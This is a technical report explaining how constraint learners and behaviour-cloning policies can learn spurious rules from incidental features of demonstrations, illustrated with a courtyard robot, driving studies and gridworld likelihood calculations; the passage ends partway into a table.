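# Causal confusion as a source of spurious constraints inferred from demonstrations

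## How a constraint is inferred from what a demonstrator avoids

Constraint learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers safety rules from examples of careful behaviour. These examples, called demonstrations, are recorded sequences of states and actions from a person or program doing a task acceptably. A constraint is a rule, separate from the reward for doing the task, that forbids certain states or actions or limits the total cost they may add up to. The program infers constraints from what the demonstrator avoids. Suppose a delivery robot records people crossing a courtyard, and all of them walk round one spot by the wall, although the shortest way runs across it. They avoid the spot because it is wet, but an overhanging roof also keeps it in shadow throughout the recordings, and the robot infers a rule against shadow.

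Nothing in the recordings contradicts the rule that the robot should avoid shade. Elsewhere, the rule can send the robot on long detours around harmless shade or let it roll straight into a sunlit puddle. Wetness is the hazard feature in this example, the property of a state that makes the demonstrator avoid it. Shadow is an incidental feature, which accompanies the hazard in the data but does not affect what the demonstrator does. Causal confusion is a learner's reliance on a feature that correlates with the demonstrator's behaviour without causing it, and a constraint that penalizes an incidental feature is a spurious constraint.

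### Rewards, costs and budgets

The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process. At each step, the robot is in some state (its position, its sensor readings), takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and reinforcement learning is the search for the policy with the highest expected total reward. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for each state and action, and a budget α for the expected total cost. If J(π, r) is the expected total reward of a policy π and J(π, c) is its expected total cost, the problem is to maximize J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ α.

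When the budget α is zero, the policy may never enter a state that carries any cost, and the constraint is hard. When α is above zero, the constraint limits expected cost and is often called soft. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a soft constraint permits even very costly states, as long as the chance of reaching them is small enough to keep the average cost within budget.

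Inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the main family of constraint learners, infers a cost from demonstrations and a known reward, whereas ordinary constrained reinforcement learning finds a policy given a known cost. The learner needs the reward to work out what the demonstrator gave up. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to the goal, but a lion occupies it, and the simulator used to train the robot doesn't include the lion. The demonstrator takes the upper bridge and earns less reward than is available in the simulator. From this, a learner can infer that something is wrong with the lower bridge, but not what it is.

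### The loop

Learning begins with the nominal policy, the behaviour that would maximize the known reward if the unknown constraint did not exist. In the courtyard, the nominal policy drives straight over the wet spot. The learner compares the states on that path with the states in the demonstrations, raises the cost of those that only the policy visits, and trains a new policy under the new cost. It repeats this until the policy reproduces the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues illustrate the process on a grid where the demonstrator takes a roundabout path to a goal. The first policy goes straight to the goal, so the learner marks the cells that only this policy's path crosses. The second policy finds another short cut, and the learner marks that too.

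The method of Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, makes the arithmetic easy to follow. In its simplest form the cost of a state is a weighted sum of the state's features. After each round, the weight of a feature rises in proportion to how much more of that feature the current policy meets than the demonstrators do. (The full method also favours some randomness in the policy, which the following sketch leaves out.)

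In the courtyard example, we assume that the straight line crosses four steps of wet, shaded ground, the detour loses 3 units of reward, both weights start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.1. The nominal policy takes the straight line and encounters four steps of wetness and four of shadow, while the pedestrians take the detour and encounter neither. Both weights therefore rise by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Crossing now carries a penalty of 4 × (0.4 + 0.4) = 3.2, which is more than the detour loses, so the retrained policy takes the detour. It now matches the pedestrians, so learning stops with half the penalty assigned to shadow, even though every step of the calculation was correct.

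### A classifier between two sets of states

The loop in effect trains the constraint function as a classifier that separates the states demonstrators visit from those a reward-seeking policy visits. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) train this classifier directly, with a loss that pulls the constraint function towards +1 on the policy's states and towards −1 on the demonstrator's. Anwar and colleagues use a neural network that outputs values near 1 for permitted states and near 0 for forbidden ones. Each update raises the output on demonstrated trajectories and lowers it on the current policy's. Where the two sets of trajectories look alike, these changes cancel, and cost builds up on whatever distinguishes them.

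Any feature that separates the two sets can acquire cost. The procedure does not check why the demonstrator stayed away. Yang and Sibai warn that if the demonstrator skips some safe states for its own reasons, the learned constraint will include those states. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) also note, in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, that some methods compute the safety of a whole trajectory as the product of the safety of its steps. A single step unlike the demonstrations is then enough to mark the entire trajectory unsafe, which can make the resulting policy very conservative.

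Repeated retraining helps keep the learned constraint from forbidding too much. Anwar and colleagues compared their loop with a plain classifier trained only to separate nominal from demonstrated trajectories. The true rule was that a four-legged simulated robot must not back up past a certain line. They then transferred each learned constraint to two other robots, one with a different body and task, the other with two disabled legs. Robots under the loop's constraint performed as well as the expert. Robots under the plain classifier broke no rules but earned less reward than robots with no constraint, because the classifier had forbidden far too much. Retraining keeps the penalty near states that a capable policy would otherwise enter for reward. This helps little in the courtyard example, because the shadow covers exactly those states.

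Newer methods still contrast two sets of examples but get the second set from a different source. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, fit a model of the robot's dynamics to the demonstrations and use it to generate nearby trajectories that would have earned more reward. These serve as synthetic examples of forbidden behaviour, which makes learning safer because no robot has to break a rule to learn it. However, a generated short cut across the wet spot also crosses the shadow, as a real one would, so it doesn't show which of the two the demonstrator was avoiding.

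### What makes a constraint spurious

A causal graph of the courtyard has an arrow from each cause to its effect. One arrow runs from the water to the detour, and two more run from the overhanging roof to the shadow it casts and the water that drips from it. No arrow runs from the shadow to the detour, yet the two occur together in every recording because the roof causes both the shadow and the water. The way the data is collected can also produce this correlation. Even without the roof, the shadow and the detour would occur together if the robot recorded only in the late afternoon, when that corner happens to be dark.

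*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the standard test, under which a correlation is causal if intervening on one variable changes the other, and spurious otherwise. For example, the tide and the brightness of the night can rise and fall together because both follow the phase of the moon, but altering the tide would not brighten the night.

For constraints, the test must change one feature while holding the others fixed. Shade slows drying, so removing the roof may also dry up the puddle after a sunny week. Pedestrians would then walk straight across, even though they were never avoiding the shadow. A better intervention is to keep the ground wet and shine a lamp on it. If people still walk round, the shadow is incidental. A learned constraint is spurious if switching on the lamp changes the penalty it assigns but not the demonstrator's behaviour.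 Both conditions are needed because a learner may have recorded an incidental feature without giving it any weight. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), the first study of the phenomenon, uses the same kind of intervention to define it for driving learned by imitation.

A constraint differs from both a copied policy and a learned reward, although causal confusion can affect all three. A copied policy maps observations directly to actions. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm whose teacher always picks up a cup that stands beside a bowl. The arm may learn to reach for the place next to the bowl. This error is a wrong movement and involves no rule against anything.

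A learned reward is closer to a constraint than a copied policy is, but a small example from Liu and colleagues shows how the two differ. The shortest path to a goal passes through a certain state and earns 10. The next shortest avoids that state and earns 9, and the demonstrator always takes it. A constraint that forbids the state explains this choice, and so does a learned penalty of, say, 1.5 for entering it. In a new environment where the second path earns only 8, a robot with the penalty takes the shortest path, which still earns 8.5, while a robot with the constraint still avoids the state. A genuine prohibition should be this rigid, but a spurious one is just as rigid, so a robot with a hard rule against shadow will go around shade however long the detour. Evidence about copied policies or learned rewards therefore bears on constraints only by analogy.

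### Confusion, overfitting and non-identifiability

When a learned constraint contains a strange rule, the program sometimes needs more data, as people often suggest. Whether it does depends on which of three problems is present.

Overfitting happens when a chance pattern in a small number of demonstrations is mistaken for a constraint. If the robot has recorded six people, and all six happened to pass to the left of a red bin, a flexible classifier can learn to penalize the right-hand side of bins. More demonstrations of the same kind cure this, because other pedestrians will soon pass on the right. Anwar and colleagues expect their network to overfit on limited data, so they add a term to the objective that pushes it to forbid as little as possible.

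Several different constraints can explain the same demonstrations equally well, a problem called non-identifiability. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) notes that if two constraints differ only in states the demonstrator never visits, it is unclear how to choose between them. To identify the constraint completely under the conditions the paper gives, the learner would need as many distinct optimal demonstrator policies as there are state-action pairs, with each policy giving up some reward to satisfy the constraint. For a grid of 100 cells with four moves in each, that means 400 policies. Kim and colleagues consider full identification too strong a goal.

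When several constraints account for a demonstration, designers usually prefer a small one. Liu and colleagues show a demonstrator's path across a grid and three constraints that account for it, each including different blocks. Preferring a small constraint keeps the middle row, which explains why the demonstrator went the long way, and drops the top and bottom rows, which explain very little. This preference doesn't help in the courtyard, because "avoid wet ground" and "avoid shaded ground" mark the same four steps and so are the same size.

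Causal confusion and non-identifiability overlap, but each can occur without the other. When water and shadow coincide in every recording, a rule against water and a rule against shadow explain the demonstrations equally well, and a learner that infers the rule against shadow has chosen the wrong one. Demonstrations can also leave a constraint undetermined without causing confusion. For example, they may not show whether a locked shed behind the courtyard is off limits, even though no incidental feature has misled the learner about it. Confusion can also occur when the learner has only one explanation to consider. Suppose the robot's sensors register brightness but not water. The learner can then explain the detour only by shadow, which is the wrong explanation. In the arithmetic above, the weight on shadow would rise for a second round, to 0.8, and account for the whole cost.

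More data of the same kind doesn't help in that last case and can make the error worse. Ramos (2026) proves a general statistical version of this in *Asymptotic emergence of statistically supported false causal interpretation under unmeasured confounding*. When the true cause is unobserved and the data contain proxies that correlate with it, the probability that a standard test will identify a proxy as a cause approaches one as the sample grows. Repeating the study is likely to confirm the mistake, since the association is real. *Causal Regularization* (2019) also distinguishes error due to finite samples from error due to confounding, which persists even when the distribution of the data is known exactly. It adds that the techniques statisticians use against overfitting can also reduce error from confounding, though only under a highly idealized model of how the confounding arises.

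Collecting more demonstrations of the same kind is hopeless only when the sensors can't detect wetness or when wetness and shade are perfectly correlated. If the sensors register both features and one puddle in fifty lies in the sun, a larger sample will contain enough exceptions that the loop can correct itself. When the policy crosses a sunlit puddle that pedestrians avoid, the paths differ only in wetness, so only the weight on wetness rises. The weight on shade falls when pedestrians walk through a dry, shaded patch that an overcautious policy goes around.

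Where the exceptions are missing, the learner needs a different kind of data, such as demonstrations of more varied tasks. Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that had to infer the walls of a maze. From demonstrations of a single task, the network inferred false walls that blocked more than half of the experiment's ten tasks. From demonstrations of all ten, it recovered approximately the real maze. This is direct evidence about inferred constraints, but it concerns non-identifiability, because the false walls came from thin coverage of the maze and not from an incidental feature. New errands, however many, would help the courtyard robot only if some of them took people through dry shade or past water in the sun.

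### Why the error stays hidden

The training loop stops once the policy reproduces the demonstrations, and a policy that avoids shadow reproduces them perfectly. Testing on held-out recordings does not expose the mistake, because the roof casts its shadow in those too. The usual scores do not expose it either. Anwar and colleagues report the reward a policy earns and how often it violates the true constraint, and both figures would be perfect in the courtyard. The error appears when the correlation breaks, in another building or after someone installs a lamp.

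What happens then depends partly on the budget. The cost inferred from the courtyard is 0.4 for each step of shadow and 0.4 for each step of water. A second robot given that cost and a budget of zero must avoid all shade, even where it is dry, and all water, even in sunlight, so it is safe but slow. With a budget of 2, it still avoids the original spot, which costs 3.2 to cross, but it will drive through four steps of sunlit water, which cost 1.6. If the first robot could not sense water, a sunlit puddle has no cost, and even a budget of zero will not keep the second robot out of it.

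Needless avoidance is easy to miss in a safety evaluation. In Anwar and colleagues' transfer test, the plain classifiers had no violations, and only their low reward showed that they were avoiding too much. A missed hazard raises the violation count, but only if the test includes a puddle in the sun.

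## A brake light on the dashboard: causal confusion in copied driving

The best-known example of causal confusion comes from driving and concerns a copied policy, not a constraint. Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to copy a policy. Engineers record what an expert saw and did at each moment, train a network to predict the action from the observation, and then let the network drive. In 2019 de Haan and colleagues named the error and illustrated it with two such networks. Both train on the same film of the road and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up as soon as the driver brakes, but the dashboard is covered for one of them. Both networks predict the driver's braking well. On the road, the network trained without the dashboard drives well, while the other brakes only when the indicator is already lit.

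Training does not correct this because the error affects so few frames. Suppose that in a 1,000-frame recording the driver switches from accelerating to braking ten times and back ten times, and that the indicator in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the previous one. A network that brakes exactly when the indicator is on gets only those 20 frames wrong. It scores 98 per cent without using any information about the road, and it will score about the same on held-out recordings. But it misses every decision to start or stop braking. When the network controls a moving car and the indicator is dark, it does not brake, so the indicator stays dark.

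In the recordings, the driver's reactions to pedestrians control the light, but once the network drives, its own actions control it. This is a case of distributional shift, in which a program receives different inputs in use than it did in training. In de Haan and colleagues' causal graph, the previous state and action together influence everything the driver now sees, including features that don't affect what the driver does next, which they call nuisance variables. Switching the light on by hand would show that it is a nuisance variable, because the driver's braking would not change. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, a learner that correctly predicts the expert's response to every such intervention must have the right causal graph.

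### More information, worse control

de Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak engine must rock a car out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. Experts trained by reinforcement learning supplied the demonstrations. One policy for each task also received the previous action, either as an extra number in the state or, in the games, as a small digit on the screen. The other policy received random noise in place of the number, or the ordinary screen. The two had identical architectures and learned from the same demonstrations.

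Policies trained with and without the previous action as an input both reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, the policies without it earned rewards close to the expert's, while those with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy given the digit predicted held-out actions better than the policy without it but scored worse in play.

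Because the researchers added the extra input themselves, these tests show that the error can occur but not how often it does. For a more natural case, they used results from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019) for two policies trained to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Both policies received an overhead view of the road, and one also received the path its own car had recently taken.

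| | With past path | Without past path |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out data (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy with more information predicted better but drove worse, which de Haan and colleagues consider strong evidence of causal confusion in realistic settings. The results are consistent with that explanation, although the collision counts vary widely. The comparison removes the whole history at once, so it does not identify which part made the driving worse. Wang and colleagues reported only that history hurt behavioural cloning, and they expected it to be useful for planning or reinforcement learning.

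### Searching among causal graphs

Statistical tests can fail to identify the causes of an expert's actions even when the recordings contain them. de Haan and colleagues found this on MountainCar with a standard method that keeps a feature as a cause if it still carries information about the action once the previous state and action are known. On its own, the stronger of two true causes shared 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, and the nuisance variable shared 0.654. Given the previous state and action, those figures fell to 0.019 and 0.027, so the method would reject both as causes. It fails because the previous state and action fully determine the car's present position, so knowing the position adds no information. Many control tasks have this property, and de Haan and colleagues conclude that finding the causes requires active intervention.

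Their remedy begins by training one network that can act on any hypothesis about the causes. With n features, each of which either is or is not a cause, there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. A string G of n ones and zeros represents each graph. The network receives the features X multiplied by G, which blanks out every feature marked zero, together with G itself:

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

During training, the program draws G at random, so the network learns to predict the expert's action from every possible subset of the features. When G has a zero for the brake light, the network drives without any input from the light.

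The program then has to find the right G, and the paper offers two ways. The first applies when the program can run policies and observe the reward. The program picks a graph, runs the matching policy for one episode and records the total reward. A linear regression over all episodes so far gives each feature a weight, according to whether policies that used it earned more or less. The program then picks another graph, favouring those with highly weighted features, and at the end it keeps the most probable one. The regression makes the search practical because thirty features allow more than a billion graphs but need only thirty weights. The drawback is that it treats each feature's contribution as independent of the others.

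The other way is to query the expert. The program runs a mixture of the policies to collect states, then selects the states where policies for different graphs disagree most. The expert says what they would do in those states, and the program scores each graph by how well its policy matches the answers. For the car, a good state to ask about would be one with a pedestrian ahead and the indicator off.

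On MountainCar and Hopper, running the policies recovered the correct graph and closed most of the reward gap within tens of episodes. Querying the expert also recovered the correct graph but closed only part of the gap. It still took far fewer queries than DAgger, a standard method that asks the expert what to do in states the learner reaches by itself. DAgger took hundreds of queries to achieve similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. Running the policies helped in all three Atari games, but querying the expert was ineffective.

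The search works only if each feature describes one thing. For the games, a separate network first compressed the screen into 30 or 50 numbers, which the researchers hoped would separate the ball, the paddles and the planted digit. To test how much this separation mattered, they scrambled MountainCar's features so that each number mixed causes with the previous action. The reward fell from −137 to −145 when they ran policies and from −140 to −165 when they queried the expert. They did not test the remedy on realistic driving.

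*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a later method that needs neither rewards nor an expert available to answer queries. The researchers start the system from deliberately varied states and record what the expert does. They then mask a feature if no variable in the starting state is statistically linked both to that feature and to the expert's subsequent actions. The method assumes, among other things, that the features are already separated and that the expert responds in the same way throughout. Under these assumptions, it never masks a true cause, though it may leave some nuisance variables in place. The researchers tested it on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching with a simulated arm.

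### Copying the last action and staying stopped

In all the control tests of 2019, the misleading input was the previous action. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) point this out and show that the same failure occurs when nobody deliberately adds that input. They call it the copycat problem. Their example is a car that waits at a red light and moves off when it turns green. A policy that repeats the previous action predicts this recording correctly at every step but one, but on the road it never moves off. They expect the problem wherever an expert's actions change slowly and the policy can infer the last action from recent observations, for instance by comparing two video frames.

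They tested this on six simulated robots, hiding the robots' velocities so that past observations would be useful to the policies. They then measured how well a separate network could predict each robot's next action from its previous nine actions alone. The clones' actions were more predictable than the experts' in all six cases. For Hopper, the prediction error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone. The more predictable clones also tended to earn less reward relative to their experts, and some clones of a running robot never started to move.

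Hiding past frames is a poor solution, because clones given two frames did better than clones given one on most of the robots. Wen and colleagues instead trained a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and trained the policy to prevent this. The policy could still keep any information that the previous action shares with the next one. On a two-legged walking robot, this raised the average reward from 592 to 1,296, compared with the expert's 2,428. The 2019 remedy reached 474 on the same task after 100 interactions with the environment, and it could not run on the two robots with the largest observations. Wen and colleagues attribute its weak results to the difficulty of separating the features.

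Another failure arises from the car's own speed. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, López and colleagues cloned an automated expert in the CARLA driving simulator, using camera images and a speed reading. A car waiting at a red light stays still in almost every frame, so low speed is correlated with no acceleration in the recordings. The clone stops too often and then has trouble starting again, which the researchers call the inertia problem.

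When Codevilla and colleagues trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, the share of test drives that ended with the car standing still rose with the number of hours. They attribute this to common behaviour accumulating in the data faster than variety. Engineers cannot simply remove the speed reading, because the car needs it to judge when to accelerate or brake. Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image, which encouraged it to use visual cues such as traffic lights and open road. In an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather, the success rate rose from 66 to 90 per cent on empty streets and from 13 to 24 per cent in dense traffic, though some cars still got stuck.

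*Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) relates these failures to sparse training data. Each variable the policy observes multiplies the number of possible situations, so the same recordings cover a smaller share of them. The car is then more likely to end up in a situation that is rare in the recordings. On this view, the failures may be due more to unfamiliar situations than to causal confusion.

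### Wrong causes or unfamiliar states

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) makes the full argument for that view. It attributes the failures to covariate shift, in which a policy meets different states from those in the recordings although the right response to each state stays the same. Feedback drives the shift, because a clone that brakes by mistake has "braking" as its previous action at the next step, so it brakes again and moves further from anything the expert did. If a clone errs with probability ε at each step of a drive lasting T steps, the worst-case total error grows as T²ε. Asking the expert for corrections along the way can reduce this to Tε. With an error rate of 1 per cent and 100 steps, the first bound is 100 wrong steps and the second is one.

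They also dispute that the 2019 tests contained a true confounder, a hidden common cause that produces a misleading correlation, because the learner could observe the previous state and action. When the learner can observe everything and the demonstrations cover every relevant situation, cloning will reach the expert's policy given unlimited data, with or without a brake light. In the example at the start of this section, the 20 frames where the driver switches include some with pedestrians ahead while the indicator is dark. With enough such frames, a flexible network can learn to respond to the road instead of the indicator. Spencer and colleagues therefore attribute the confusion to too little data or too restricted a network.

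Their experiments partly support their claims. They cloned experts from 25 demonstrations each, with and without the previous action as an input. The extra input did no harm on MountainCar, where the average reward was −105.4 with it and −107.8 without. But it reduced the reward from 3,353 to 2,919 on a four-legged robot and from 5,349 to 4,451 on the two-legged walker, with large variation between runs. They also report that earlier experiments in which cloning had done badly, including those of 2019, gave reasonable results when repeated with stronger optimization and different networks.

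This diagnosis is hard to fault for the brake light. The causal account still has a practical advantage there, because it identifies the input to remove, and engineers never have unlimited data. The causal account is strongest when the learner cannot observe some of the causes. Spencer and colleagues accept that a clone would then fail however much data it had.

Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, built such a case. A simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze in a wind that it cannot sense. The expert can observe which way the robot faces, while the clone has only a compass that the wind disturbs. When the wind blew as it had in the demonstrations, standard methods scored about as well as versions that ignored the compass, and occasionally better. When the wind changed, all four standard methods failed every time in both the medium and the large maze.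 Versions without the compass reached the goal in 74 to 91 per cent of attempts in the medium maze, but they needed a causal diagram of the task, which the researchers supplied. Tagor and colleagues also observe that remedies for covariate shift change which states count most in training but rely on a fixed link between observation and expert action, which a hidden cause can alter.

Other papers from 2026 are similarly divided. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* shows that cloning can produce a systematically biased policy when the recorded states contain measurement errors. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* treats causal confusion as related to covariate shift but distinct from it. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues consider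 the whole family of problems unsolved, whichever name is used, because no remedy for one has been shown to work on another.

Their own case is a small network that learns from a human operator to correct a large robot model. The correction is the operator's action minus the model's. If the small network receives the model's action as input, it can cancel that action and try to produce the operator's whole action itself. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the large model alone succeeded in 57.5 per cent of trials. Adding a correcting network that received the model's action lowered the rate to 40.0 per cent, while adding one that did not raised it to 95.0 per cent. Guo and colleagues call the problem causal confusion and prove that the flawed design is equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch, whatever the amount of data. A perfect clone would do the job well, but the design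 fails because a small network cannot learn the whole task from a handful of corrections. This explanation is close to Spencer and colleagues' diagnosis.

### From a wrong trigger to a lasting cost

All this evidence concerns copied policies, and only part of it carries over to constraints. A confused policy copies the wrong trigger for an action, such as braking when the light is on, while a confused constraint learner penalizes the wrong property, such as shade. The policy's mistake is limited to one task, and engineers who want the car to do something else will usually record new demonstrations and clone again. But designers can reuse a constraint, as Anwar and colleagues did, so a penalty on shade learned in the courtyard would apply to every new errand the delivery robot runs.

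As in the 2019 argument, the courtyard robot can predict behaviour well while relying on the wrong cause. The feedback differs, because the indicator is an effect of the driver's own action and its link with pedestrians breaks as soon as the network takes over, while the courtyard's shadow falls in the same place whoever crosses. Constraint learners also run their own policies during training, which gives them some protection that cloning lacks. If a constraint learner penalised driving with the indicator dark, its policy would start braking on empty roads. The demonstrators drive on there with the indicator dark, so comparing their behaviour with the policy's would lower the penalty again.

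de Haan and colleagues saw comparable protection in generative adversarial imitation learning, which also trains by comparing a policy's own runs with the demonstrations. On Hopper, it did about equally well with and without the previous action. In the windy maze of Tagor and colleagues, the same method never reached the goal once the wind had changed. Its training runs had taken place in the same wind as the demonstrations, so nothing in them had shown that the compass was misleading. The courtyard resembles the maze in this respect, because the shadow and the water coincide in the robot's own runs too.

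One of the 2019 remedy's two search methods also fails in constraint learning. That method runs candidate policies and keeps the one with the highest reward, which works when the reward measures everything that matters. In constraint learning, the known reward leaves out the hazard, so the search would favour whichever policy drove straight through the puddle. The other method, asking the demonstrator, can still be used. The most useful questions would be about sunlit puddles and dry shade, where a rule against water and a rule against shadow give different results.

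## Coloured cells and a floor obstacle: constraint inference in gridworlds

A gridworld is a simulated floor divided into cells, which a program crosses one cell at a time. It is small enough for researchers to calculate how often a demonstrator should take each route, and so how easily a constraint learner will mistake a colour for a hazard. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) presents a method for choosing between rival constraints in such worlds. Later methods have the same aim, which *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes as finding the smallest set of constraints that best explains the demonstrations. Because these methods infer constraints, they bear on spurious constraints more directly than the driving studies do.

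The method refines an older argument. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, reasoned that if a skilled demonstrator passes up a more efficient route, that route must break a rule the learner doesn't know. Their program samples more efficient routes and labels each cell safe or unsafe, so that demonstrated routes contain only safe cells and every more efficient route contains at least one unsafe cell. Suppose a more efficient route crosses cells 4, 5 and 6. If demonstrators have crossed 4 and 6 in other demonstrations, cell 5 must be unsafe. If they have crossed only cell 4, then 5, 6 or both may be unsafe, and the argument gives no reason to prefer any of these answers.

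Recent work has the same gap. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a demonstrator does as well as the constraint allows, any trajectory with higher reward must break the constraint in at least one step, but the proof doesn't identify which one. During training, their method raises the average cost over that whole trajectory, so it can also assign cost to harmless steps on the way to a hazard.

### From rewards to probabilities

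Scobee and Sastry rank the possible constraints by how likely they make the demonstrations. They assume that demonstrators usually choose routes with high rewards but sometimes settle for less. The probability of a trajectory ξ then grows exponentially with its total reward R(ξ):

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(R) over every trajectory possible without the unknown constraint, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

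Adding a constraint C deletes every trajectory that breaks it. The others keep their values of exp(R), but the sum shrinks to Z(C), so each of them becomes more probable. If N independent demonstrations all obey C, their joint probability is

P(D | C) = exp(R(ξ₁)) × … × exp(R(ξ_N)) / Z(C)^N

If even one demonstration breaks C, the probability is zero. Otherwise the numerator is the same for every candidate, so the best constraint is the one with the smallest Z(C). A constraint shrinks this sum in proportion to the probability of the trajectories it deletes under the nominal model, the one without the constraint. The learner should therefore choose the constraint that removes the most nominal probability without excluding any demonstration. A constraint that removes half of the probability makes each demonstration twice as likely, and a set of ten demonstrations 1,024 times as likely.

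Under the exclusion condition, a single pedestrian who walks through the courtyard's puddle rules out the constraint against water, however many others go round it. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this strictness and leave a more tolerant version to future work.

### Cells, moves and colours

The method uses three kinds of constraint. A state constraint forbids one state, such as a cell. An action constraint forbids one action everywhere, such as moving diagonally up and left. A feature constraint forbids everything with a certain property, such as being blue. Scobee and Sastry's example is a general model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². For a particular car on a particular road, a speed limit may forbid all states above 100 km/h, and a weak engine may rule out all accelerations above 4 m/s².

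To compare the three kinds of constraint on one scale, the program calculates what share of nominal trajectories would touch each cell, use each action or meet each feature at least once. A trajectory that crosses five blue cells counts only once, because a single crossing would be enough to rule it out if blue were forbidden.

This common scale favours broad rules. If a hazardous cell is blue, every route through it also crosses blue, so a rule against blue removes at least as much probability as a rule against the cell. The broader rule scores at least as high until a demonstrator crosses blue somewhere else. This helps when the feature is the real hazard, because the learner can generalize from one wet cell to all wet ground. Designers also need features if they want to reuse a constraint, because a rule about a single cell has no meaning on another map. But the calculation equally favours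 any incidental feature that covers the hazard.

### Why the likelihood alone forbids too much

The likelihood does not reward permissiveness, so if the learner may forbid any combination of states and actions, the constraint that forbids everything the demonstrators did not do always scores best. In the courtyard, this constraint would forbid every paving stone that nobody happened to step on. It would make the demonstrations as probable as possible, but the robot could do nothing except repeat them.

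McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, found the same tendency when they extended the method to worlds where actions have uncertain results. Their constraints limit the chance of slipping into a forbidden cell. For any cell the program forbids, the lowest limit consistent with the demonstrations gives the highest likelihood, so the learner assumes that experts tolerate no more risk than they have shown.

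Scobee and Sastry discuss several ways to restrict the candidate constraints, including a designer-supplied library of plausible constraints and a penalty on large sets. With the penalty, the program would in principle have to compare every combination of constraints, and the cells of a 9-by-9 grid alone have 2⁸¹ combinations. The penalty also gives little protection against a spurious colour constraint, because Scobee and Sastry measure a set's size by the number of single states, actions and features in it. "Avoid blue" therefore counts as one constraint even if it covers thirty cells.

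The method uses a greedy algorithm, which adds one constraint at a time. It picks the single state, action or feature that would remove the most probability if forbidden, recalculates how demonstrators should behave under that constraint, and then picks the next. After two picks, the constraints provably cover at least 75 per cent of the probability that the best possible pair would cover. The guarantee falls to about 70 per cent after three picks and never drops below 63 per cent.

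The program stops adding constraints when the next one would reduce the mismatch between predicted and demonstrated routes by no more than a chosen threshold. Scobee and Sastry measure this mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. From the formulas above, a constraint that removes a share p of the remaining probability reduces the mismatch by −ln(1 − p). At Scobee and Sastry's preferred threshold of 0.1, the program therefore stops once no candidate removes more than about 9.5 per cent of the remaining probability.

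### Three routes and a blue cell

An example invented for this report shows how these rules can select a colour. Three routes lead to a goal. Route A crosses a hazardous cell that happens to be blue. Route B crosses a harmless blue cell and earns 2 units less reward than A. Route C crosses no blue cells and earns the same reward as A.

The nominal weights are 1 for A, e⁻² (about 0.135) for B, and 1 for C, for a total of 2.135. Forbidding the hazardous cell deletes A and removes 1/2.135 of the probability, or about 47 per cent. Forbidding blue deletes both A and B and removes about 53 per cent. Unless a demonstration uses B, the program will choose the rule against blue. Only C is then left, so the predictions match the demonstrations perfectly and the program stops.

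The extra 6 percentage points come from B, a route that demonstrators seldom have reason to take. The argument from better routes doesn't apply to B, which is worse than the route they took, or to A, which is no better than C. In Scobee and Sastry's model, demonstrators occasionally take poor routes, so B's absence counts as evidence against blue.

More demonstrations can correct this mistake. Under the true constraint, people choose between B and C and use B with probability 0.135/1.135, or about 12 per cent. The rule against blue remains possible only if nobody uses B, which has probability 0.88¹⁰, or about 0.28, over ten demonstrations and about 0.08 over twenty. Once someone uses B, the program excludes the rule and picks the hazardous cell instead.

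The speed of the correction depends on how much reward B loses:

| Reward lost on route B | Removed by forbidding the cell | Removed by forbidding blue | Chance that a demonstration uses B | Chance that blue survives 20 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
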